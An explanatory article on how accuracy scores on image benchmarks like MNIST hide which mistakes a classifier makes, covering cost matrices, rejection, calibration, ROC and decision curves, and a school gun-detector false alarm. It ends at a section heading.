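# Why Image Benchmarks Such as MNIST Understate the Cost of Misclassification, and How Safety-Critical Benchmarks Differ

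## What does an accuracy score on MNIST measure?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the mid-1990s to compare image-recognition programs. They usually summarise a program's performance by its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which mistakes a program made. This matters because programs of the same general kind now help to decide whether a car brakes or a patient sees a specialist, where some mistakes can do far more harm than others.

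A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For MNIST, the inputs are images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Developers fit the classifier to a training set of images labelled with the correct digit, then score it on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A classifier can memorise its training images, so developers need unfamiliar ones to test whether it can read digits in general.

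Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the share it labels wrongly. Each test image i has a loss Lᵢ, which is 0 if the assigned label matches the true one and 1 if it does not. The error rate on n images is the average loss, (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. Reading a 4 as a 9 and reading a 1 as a 7 each give a loss of 1, whatever the digit was for.

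Other image benchmarks use the same rule for their main scores. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The most used version of ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds.

A confusion matrix describes a classifier's behaviour more fully than accuracy does. It is a table that counts how often each true class received each label. For MNIST it has ten rows and ten columns. The diagonal cells count the correct answers, and each of the other 90 cells counts a different kind of mistake. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images, so two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make quite different mistakes, which matters when some mistakes are more serious than others.

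A classifier is often used to detect one thing, such as a tumour on a scan, and it can then make two kinds of mistake. In a miss, or false negative, it fails to report a tumour that is there. In a false alarm, or false positive, it reports a tumour that is not there.

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score as the label. A clear 4 might score 0.99 as a 4, while a sloppy one might score 0.51 as a 4 and 0.48 as a 9. Both count as correct, although anyone acting on the second label would want to know that 9 scored almost as high.

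### Census workers and high-school students

The MNIST digits come from a contest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 1992, because the US Census Bureau wanted to know how well machines could read handwriting on its forms. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) reports that 2,100 Census field workers wrote the training characters by filling in boxes on a form. Another 1,300 field workers never returned their forms, so the training set probably came from the more careful writers. For the test, 500 high-school students filled in the form as a short exercise in class.

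Wilkinson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 450 of the Census writers, and it mislabelled 1.7% of the digits from other Census writers but 6.8% of the students' digits. When they trained it on students instead, it mislabelled 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of the Census workers'. The students' handwriting was evidently more varied and covered most of what the Census workers did. Some of the variety was ordinary. For example, far more students put a bar through the 7. Eastman Kodak submitted one system in two versions that differed only in whether the training images included crossed sevens, and adding them cut the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%.

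A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. This shift upset the contestants, many of whom had measured error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training data. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* explains why LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories then reshuffled the digits. Their methods matched the size of a model to the quantity and complexity of its training data, on the assumption that the test data would be of the same kind. They acknowledged that such a mismatch could well occur in a real application, but thought it prudent, and usually possible, to guard against it.

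So they put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set. They filled each set to 60,000 with digits from the Census workers, scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, and centred it in a 28-by-28 image. The result was the Modified NIST set, or MNIST. In their experiments they used all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 of the test images, and those 10,000 became the standard test set.

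The reshuffling was sensible for comparing learning methods. If a method fails because its designers had never seen a crossed seven, we learn little about the method. But the reshuffling also removed the contest's most practical finding from the benchmark. A bank or a census office will have to read handwriting from people unlike those in its training data, and an MNIST score doesn't measure how much worse the classifier would then do.

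The score also depends on accidents of how the dataset was assembled. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits to their writers and reconstructed the 50,000 test images that the original group had left out and that were later lost. They found that students wrote 5,001 of the 10,000 standard test images and only 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999. The employees' digits are so clean that they add little to the total error. They also found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. A classifier trained on properly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test, so a good MNIST score partly reflects a fit to this error.

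### The 82 mistakes of LeNet-5

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), the paper most closely associated with MNIST, compared many methods on the 10,000 test images. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values for each digit, had an error rate of 12%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new image according to the most similar training images, had an error rate of 5.0%. The paper's own model, LeNet-5, had an error rate of 0.95%. It is a convolutional neural network, which detects the same small features, such as edges and line endings, at every position in the image. Adding 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits (shifted, stretched or slanted) to the training set lowered its error rate to 0.8%.

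LeNet-5's 0.8% error rate on MNIST corresponds to 82 misread digits, and the paper shows each one with its true label and LeNet-5's label. LeCun and colleagues judged some of these digits ambiguous. Several others were easy for a person to read but written in a style that was rare in the training set. The error rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

Yadav and Bottou's findings allow a rough estimate of the error rate for each kind of writer. If nearly all of the 82 mistakes were on the students' digits, as the cleanness of the other half suggests, the error rate would be about 1.6% for students and close to zero for Census employees. The published 0.8% would match neither rate, because it would be an average over the half-and-half mixture of writers that resulted from how the group filled its sets.

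Early in their paper, LeCun and colleagues write that the measure of real interest is a system's error rate in the field, and that the test set serves to estimate it. How precisely the test set's 10,000 images can estimate that rate is a separate question.

### What happens when the classifier may decline

The same researchers also measured rejection, also called abstention, in which a classifier leaves an image to a person instead of answering. Later users of MNIST have mostly ignored this measurement. The system rejects an image when the gap between its best and second-best scores falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer mistakes among the remaining answers but more work for people.

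In the earlier comparison, LeCun and colleagues measured this as the share of test digits each classifier had to reject to bring its error rate on the rest down to 0.5%. They remark in both papers that this matters more than the raw error rate in many applications. The table gives their figures from the earlier paper.

| Classifier | Raw error rate | Rejected to reach 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, straightened digits | 2.4% | 8.1% |
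| LeNet-1, a smaller early network | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Tangent distance, a nearest-neighbour method that tolerates small distortions | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Soft margin classifier, a support vector machine | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| LeNet-4 with a nearest-neighbour last stage | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-4 with a last stage retrained for each test digit | 1.1% | 1.4% |
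| Boosted LeNet-4, three networks combined | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Five of these classifiers have the same raw error rate, 1.1%, but their rejection rates range from 1.4% to 1.9%. Three of the five are versions of LeNet-4 that differ only in the last stage, and their accuracy scores show no benefit from the changes to that stage.

The plain version of LeNet-4 and the version with the retrained last stage both have a raw error rate of 1.1%, or about 110 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. In the retrained version, the mistakes are more concentrated among the digits with a narrow gap between the top two scores, so a threshold on that gap can catch them with fewer rejections. To reach an error rate of 0.5% on the remaining digits, the plain version has to reject 180. About 49 of the other 9,820 are still wrong, so the rejections catch about 61 mistakes and send about 119 correctly read digits to a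 person unnecessarily. The retrained version also has to catch about 61 mistakes, but it needs only 140 rejections, so it sends about 79 correctly read digits to a person.

These differences amount to a few dozen digits on one test set and were calculated from rounded percentages, so the exact ranking is not reliable. The NIST contest had already produced a clearer example. One entry, from OCR Systems, mislabelled 1.56% of the test digits, almost the same as the 1.57% mislabelled by a person who classified 10,000 of them at about two per second. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues found that when systems could reject doubtful digits, this entry's error rate improved much less satisfactorily than those of the other entries. For an office that planned to have clerks check the doubtful cases, an entry with a worse raw score might have been the better purchase. The organisers warned buyers not to choose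 a system based on the contest and advised them to test any system on data from their own application.

### A bank's terms for a check reader

LeNet-5 was also the core of a system for reading the amounts on bank checks. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) describes that system at length.

The amount on a check is written in both numerals and words. The system read only the numerals, which it first had to find. Business checks have no standard layout, and the date or check number can be mistaken for the amount, so the system picked out several candidate areas and cut each into pieces of ink. A piece might be a whole digit or part of one, so the system kept many possible groupings. LeNet-5 then scored each grouping against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for stray marks and badly cut characters. (MNIST has no such class; every image in it is a whole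 digit, already cut out and centred.) Finally, the system used a set of rules to discard any string that could not be a valid amount, and chose the remaining reading with the lowest total penalty.

The last step was to decide whether to trust that reading. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) gives a way to turn the penalties into a probability. If C is the penalty of the best reading, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the penalties of all the valid readings, including the best one, the probability is e^(−C) / (e^(−C₁) + e^(−C₂) + …). It is close to 1 when all the other readings have much higher penalties, and at most about one half when another reading is about as good as the best. Checks whose confidence fell below a set threshold went to a human operator.

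The bank had said that an automatic reader would pay for itself once it could read 50% of the checks with less than 1% error, with people handling the rest. The researchers wrote this as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. Le Cun and colleagues report exactly those figures on a natural mixture of business and personal checks, and count them as above the threshold of economic viability.

On 646 business checks that the software had sorted as machine-printed, the results were better. LeCun and colleagues compared the new system with its predecessor on the same checks:

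| System | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 68% | 1% | 31% |
| New system | 82% | 1% | 17% |

Each system misread six or seven checks. The earlier one left about 200 for clerks to read and the new one left about 110, so the whole improvement was that clerks had about 90 fewer checks to read. The researchers credited this to a larger network with more training data, better use of the rules for valid amounts, and a design that made the system easier to adjust. NCR, which makes equipment for banks, built the system into its check-reading machines, and the first bank began using it in June 1996.

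If the check reader had been scored the way people score MNIST, its accuracy on the mixed checks would have been 50%. Switching off rejection would have raised that score, because a guess is sometimes correct and a rejected check never counts as correct. A system scored only on accuracy should therefore always guess. The bank would have objected, since guessing on the doubtful half of its checks would almost certainly have broken the 1% limit, which existed because a wrong amount cost the bank much more than a clerk's time.

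The bank had a price for errors, but the digit benchmark on which the same researchers compared their recognisers had none. They had to add the rejection measurement themselves to get anything similar.

The bank's rule was crude because it counted a misread check as one error whatever the amount. Reading a 1 as a 7 makes the amount wrong by $600 if the digit is in the hundreds column, but by only six cents if it is the final digit of the cents. Still, the rule distinguished three outcomes, while accuracy distinguishes only two, and that changed which system was worth buying.

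### MNIST as a practice problem

The best methods now label about 99.87% of the MNIST test images correctly, leaving around 13 mistakes, and few people still treat the record as a goal. But the dataset remains in wide use. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) describes it as a fundamental benchmark for image classification. Students meet it as the "Hello World" of deep learning, the standard first exercise, as in the lecture text *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025).

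In much of this work nobody acts on the labels, so counting every mistake equally does no harm. *Initialization of a Polyharmonic Cascade, Launch and Testing* (2025) tests a new kind of learning architecture on MNIST, and states that the aim is to verify that the architecture works at all, not to approach the record. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses the digits to study an odd effect called subliminal learning on a small scale. One network learns to classify digits. A second network, with the same starting values, then learns only to copy some spare outputs of the first on images of pure noise. Although its training includes no digits, the second network then labels the MNIST digits far better than chance.

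## Why can two classifiers with the same accuracy do different amounts of harm?

When people or machines act on a classifier's labels, the harm depends on the kinds of mistakes it makes as well as their number. Suppose a car brakes whenever its classifier reports a pedestrian. The test set has 10,000 images, 200 of which show a pedestrian. Classifier A misses 10 pedestrians and raises 90 false alarms, while classifier B misses 90 and raises 10 false alarms. Each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 99.0% accurate.

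Here, a false alarm, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, counts as 1 unit of harm, and a miss, which can mean hitting someone, counts as 100. These values are only for illustration, and most people would set the second one much higher. The table also includes two programs that ignore the image.

| Program | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 90 | 99.0% | 1,090 |
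| Classifier B | 90 | 10 | 99.0% | 9,010 |
| Never reports a pedestrian | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 20,000 |
| Always reports a pedestrian | 0 | 9,800 | 2.0% | 9,800 |

B costs more than eight times as much as A because 80 of its errors are misses where A's are false alarms, and each miss costs 99 units more than a false alarm. B costs only slightly less than the program that always reports a pedestrian, which is 2% accurate. The program that never reports one is 98% accurate and costs the most of the four.

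### Choosing the cheaper action

A cost matrix is a table of such prices. Like a confusion matrix, it has a cell for every combination of true class and assigned label, but each cell holds a cost instead of a count. This is the one for the pedestrian example:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a pedestrian | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier reports nothing | 100 | 0 |

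The totals above come from multiplying each count in the confusion matrix by its cost and adding the results. Dividing them by the 10,000 images gives an average cost per image of 0.109 for A and 0.901 for B. These averages estimate each classifier's expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability.

The same costs can also be used to choose a label for each image. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. If C(i, j) is the cost of assigning label i when the true class is j, and P(j) is the probability that the image belongs to class j, then the expected cost of label i is the sum of P(j) × C(i, j) over all classes j.

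With two classes and no cost for correct decisions, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the image shows a pedestrian. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false_alarm. Driving on is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_miss. Braking is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_false_alarm < p × c_miss.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, start from the same inequality. Adding p × c_false_alarm to both sides gives c_false_alarm < p × (c_false_alarm + c_miss), and so the car should brake when

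p > c_false_alarm / (c_false_alarm + c_miss).

For the pedestrian example, this decision threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If the probability of a pedestrian is 3%, the expected loss is 0.97 for braking and 3 for driving on, so the car should brake even though the road is very probably clear.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 1/2, and the best label is the more probable one. Most classifiers output the most probable label by default, so a developer who keeps that default treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

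The cost of a mistake can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card purchases. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate purchase earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%.

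The rule can also change a label when there are more than two classes. The previous section described a sloppy 4 that scored 0.51 as a 4 and 0.48 as a 9. If those scores are treated as probabilities, and reading a 9 as a 4 costs 3 while reading a 4 as a 9 costs 1, the expected cost is about 1.44 for answering "4" and 0.51 for answering "9". The system should therefore answer "9".

Cost matrices are easy to fill in inconsistently. Elkan found an example in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was. The matrix includes the profit the bank misses by refusing a good customer but omits the profit it makes by accepting one. Elkan compares a bank that has one customer for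 each of the four outcomes, and so loses 4 units, with a bank that has four customers who borrow and repay, and so gains 4. The true difference is 8 units, but the matrix gives 6.

This mistake does not change individual decisions. Under either the published matrix or a corrected one, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above one in six. But it distorts comparisons between groups with different shares of good and bad customers. The pedestrian matrix avoids the problem if each entry is the extra cost compared with the best decision for that image. Braking for a real pedestrian has some cost, but its entry is zero because no other decision would have been better.

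### When accuracy is good enough

Accuracy and expected cost rank classifiers in the same order when every mistake costs the same. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier's regret as the average extra cost of its decisions compared with perfect ones. If a miss and a false alarm each cost 1/2, the paper's equation is accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret. A and B each have a regret of 100 × 1/2 / 10,000, or 0.005, so each has an accuracy of 99.0%.

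The two measures also agree when one classifier has fewer misses than another and no more false alarms, or fewer false alarms and no more misses. That classifier is more accurate and does less harm, however the two types of error are weighted. In both cases, the mix of classes in the test set has to match the mix in use, because a classifier that rarely raises false alarms looks better on a test set with few pedestrians.

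When people act on a classifier's results, its two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine a domain where it would not matter which mistake a system made. Their example is a mushroom classifier, where calling a poisonous mushroom edible is far worse than the reverse. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. By their reckoning, choosing a screening model by its accuracy amounts to treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

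### Why the probabilities have to be right

A threshold of 1% is useful only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 1% of the images it scores at 0.01 should show a pedestrian. A neural network's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, even though they usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

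In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's risk estimates by 10. The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so any score based only on the ranking stays the same. But a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy. If the same thing happened to the pedestrian classifier, an image with a true probability of 5% would score 0.5%, and the car would drive on, at an expected cost of 5 instead of 0.95.

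A low threshold is demanding because the classifier has to distinguish a probability of 0.5% from one of 2%. Accuracy depends only on whether each score falls on the right side of 50%, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier does so.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate changes. Developers often train on equal numbers of images with and without the thing they want to detect, although it is much rarer in use. Elkan derives a correction, which is easiest to apply to odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not). Suppose half the training images show a pedestrian, but only 2% of the images in use do. The odds of a pedestrian are then 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 49 in use, so the system should divide the odds for each image by 49. A stated probability of 30% falls to about 0.9%, which is just below the threshold, so the car should drive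 on. The correction assumes that pedestrians and empty roads each look the same in training as in use.

A simpler remedy for a badly calibrated classifier is to try many thresholds on labelled images and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. According to Flores and colleagues, choosing the best threshold this way is equivalent to recalibrating the model first. Either way, developers need labelled images that resemble those the system will process.

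### Adding prices to MNIST

Some researchers have assigned different penalties to different MNIST errors to test methods that take such differences into account. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, changed the loss that a network minimises during training. The usual loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. If the network gives an image of a 4 a 0.6 probability of being a 4, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to 9 or to 1. Ho and Wookey added a penalty for probability given to a particular wrong digit.

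There are 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. For each, Ho and Wookey trained one small network with the usual loss and another with the new one. Every mistake cost $1, and the mistake being targeted cost an extra $19. The table shows the averages over the 90 pairs of networks, on test sets of 17,500 images.

| Training loss | Costly confusions | Error rate | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
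| Usual | 6.67 | 3.56% | $0.0428 |
| With the added penalty | 2.57 | 3.62% | $0.0390 |

The loss with the added penalty prevented about four of the chosen confusions per network but added about 15 ordinary mistakes. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the usual loss, although it does about 10% more harm in total. But on these figures, the added penalty reduces total harm only if the chosen confusion is more than about three and a half times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

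Ho and Wookey also turned MNIST into a two-class problem, with one digit standing for a rare disease that made up about 1% of the images. A miss cost $2,000 and a false alarm $100. Here the effect was much larger:

| Method | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, threshold of 50% | 45.4 | 12.7 | 0.37% | $5.78 |
| Usual loss, threshold chosen to maximise F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | 0.33% | $4.11 |
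| Loss weighted by cost | 16.1 | 127.2 | 0.91% | $2.81 |

F1, a common score, combines the share of target cases that a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, but it does not account for the cost of each kind of error. With the weighted loss, the error rate more than doubled, but the cost fell by half.

This is good evidence that accuracy can point to the wrong classifier, but weaker evidence that developers need a special loss. With these costs, the best threshold for a calibrated classifier is 100/2,100, or about 5%. Ho and Wookey did not make the obvious comparison, which was to test the usual networks at that threshold. Elkan advises training in the ordinary way and using the costs only when making the decision. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof (2003) compared three ways of allowing for costs in one domain: changing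 the mix of training examples, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix. All three gave the same trade-offs between misses and false alarms.

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, applied costs to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Some training methods make it possible to prove that no alteration below a certain size will change the classifier's label for a given image. Zhang and Evans adapted one of these methods to focus on the label changes that matter most.

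"Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples" describes MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets with no obvious cost matrix that would be meaningful for security, so it uses several invented ones. One of these treats only the misreading of a 4 as a 9 as harmful. With the original training method, 10.08% of the 4s could not be proven safe from small alterations that would cause this error. With the paper's cost-sensitive method, that figure was 1.02%, and the error rate on unaltered digits fell from 3.39% to 3.00%.

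Another of their matrices was loosely based on a check forger who wants to turn small digits into larger ones. The cost was the square of the difference between the digits, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64 and turning it into a 2 cost 1. Their method reduced the average cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

A real forger would care much more about the digit's position than about the squared difference between the digits. Changing a 1 to a 9 gains $800 in the hundreds column but only eight cents in the last column. MNIST digits are not part of any amount, so nobody can work out from the dataset how much money each misclassification would cost.

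Experiments with invented prices can therefore test whether a method replaces expensive mistakes with cheap ones, and how much accuracy it loses by doing so. Both papers give convincing evidence of this for small networks. But the dollar figures are not estimates of harm, and different prices would have made the same methods look more or less useful.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

The usual objection to this is that the costs are often unknown or disputed. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that developers seldom know either the costs or the base rates precisely, and that both can change after a system is in use. In fraud detection, for example, the amount of fraud changes every month.

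But a rough estimate of the harm from each kind of error is often enough to choose a classifier. In the pedestrian example, A does less harm than B whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, so people who consider a miss 10, 100 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm should all choose A. The table shows which of the four programs does the least harm for every possible ratio.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest program |
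|---|---|
| Less than 1/11 | Never reports a pedestrian |
| 1/11 to 1 | Classifier B |
| 1 to 971 | Classifier A |
| More than 971 | Always reports a pedestrian |

Someone who thinks a miss is more than 971 times as bad as a false alarm needs either a better classifier than A or a lower threshold for A.

ROC analysis is a general way to make such comparisons. (The initials stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection.) It describes a classifier by its hit rate, the share of pedestrians it reports, and its false alarm rate, the share of empty roads on which it reports one. A has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, and B has 55% and 0.1%. These rates do not depend on the costs or on how common pedestrians are, so one can add that information later:

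expected cost = base rate × (1 − hit rate) × c_miss + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate × c_false_alarm.

Each classifier can be plotted as a point on a graph with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. If it outputs probabilities, moving its threshold traces a curve. Provost and Fawcett show that, whatever the costs and base rates, the option with the lowest expected cost always lies on the upper-left edge of the smallest convex shape containing all the points. Developers can discard everything below that edge and postpone the final choice until they know the costs and base rates. They can also use cost curves, which present the same information with expected cost on the vertical axis, so the lowest line at any point belongs to the best classifier under those conditions.

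Misclassification costs matter when choosing a classifier because often no single classifier is best at all of them. *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) compared ROC curves for several learning methods on standard datasets. According to Provost and Fawcett's later summary, one classifier was best at all costs and base rates on only one of the ten datasets. On the others, the best choice depended on the costs and base rates.

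Many researchers reduce the ROC curve to the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. But classifiers with the same AUC, like those with the same accuracy, can do different amounts of harm. Provost and Fawcett imagine 100 cases, half of them positive. One classifier puts 20 positive cases at the top of its ranking and orders the rest at random, while another puts 20 negative cases at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. The first is better for someone who will act on fewer than 50 cases, and the second for someone who will act on more.

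Medical statisticians have a more direct method, decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, and the threshold formula implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. It is easier to say how many biopsies are acceptable than how much worse a missed cancer is, but both answers give the same information.

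The method then calculates the net benefit of a model at threshold t:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Here n is the number of cases, and the last factor converts false alarms into an equivalent number of correct detections. At a threshold of 1/101, A's net benefit is equivalent to finding 189 pedestrians in 10,000 images with no false alarms. The equivalent number is 110 for B and 102 for always reporting a pedestrian.

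Vickers and colleagues describe an imaginary test for prostate cancer that finds 40% of the dangerous cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. One patient in ten has a dangerous cancer, so the test is 85% accurate. Doing no biopsies would be 90% accurate. At a threshold of 10%, however, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies, while doing no biopsies has a net benefit of zero.

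A decision curve shows the net benefit at every reasonable threshold, because patients differ in how high a risk they would need to face before agreeing to a procedure. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, since they think it would be unreasonable to insist on a higher risk. To the objection that nobody knows the threshold, they reply that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision, and there is no point in evaluating it for that purpose. This seems right for a system that is already in use, because any rule for acting on its output implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It is less helpful to a researcher who has to compare models before knowing who will use them.

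For that situation, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the cost over a range of thresholds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Apart from a constant factor, it already equals the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, if the decision-maker always uses the threshold that matches the costs. Critics had objected that doctors would never consider most of these thresholds, so Flores and colleagues derived a version that averages only over a plausible range.

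They tested it on predictions of breast cancer. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines and researchers have put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The lowest threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who will not, and the highest implies about 32 times. Flores and colleagues compared three ordinary models with one that they had adjusted for a threshold of 2%. On the full Brier score, where lower is better, the adjusted model was clearly the worst, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. On the score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3% only, it was the best, with 0.000545 against 0.000662, so the choice was clear even though experts disagree about the exact threshold. However, this is one dataset, and the range was centred close to the threshold for which they had adjusted the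 model.

Such methods are still uncommon in machine learning. Flores and colleagues used a language model to check which scores appeared in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on two-class problems reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or similar measures.

These answers to the objection work best for two-class decisions, where there is only one ratio to argue about. Ten digits can be confused in 90 ways and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in 999,000, and each confusion needs its own estimate of harm. Flores and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes to future work, and Provost and Fawcett warn that ROC analysis quickly becomes unwieldy as classes are added. In practice, developers can often avoid most of these estimates by considering the harm of actions instead of labels. If a car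 brakes in the same way for an adult, a child and a cyclist, confusing one with another does no harm, and the developers need to estimate only the harm of braking and of not braking.

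## How does a wrong label turn into harm?

A wrong label causes harm only when a person or machine acts on it, and there is often time to correct it first. A cost matrix assigns a fixed penalty to each kind of mistake, but in a working system the harm depends on who checks the label, what happens by default and how much time remains to correct the mistake.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

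Omnilert sells software that searches images from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023. When the software rates an object above a set threshold, Omnilert's staff review the image and decide whether to pass it on. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals receive the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes".

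On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
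| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Staff had corrected the mistake within about two minutes, but the police still came 17 minutes later. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag. The four students later filed a lawsuit. According to Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, they allege that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, and that officers made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

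Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to the findings quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than simply mistaking a crisp packet for a gun. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers.

The investigators also explained how the principal initially missed the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. A user who does this on a phone could overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

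Investigators heard that principals had received training before the system went live, but they could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving everyone from text messages to Omnilert's app, and holding training twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations.

The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. But software can ignore race and still raise more false alarms about some groups than others, so only a comparison of false alarm rates could show whether it is biased. Allen and his friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no test of the software could answer.

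The students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the company, the county, the school board and individual officials as defendants. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such detectors until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The students and the school system agree that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes, so much of the case concerns what people did with a label that their colleagues had already corrected.

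### Why almost every alert about a rare thing is false

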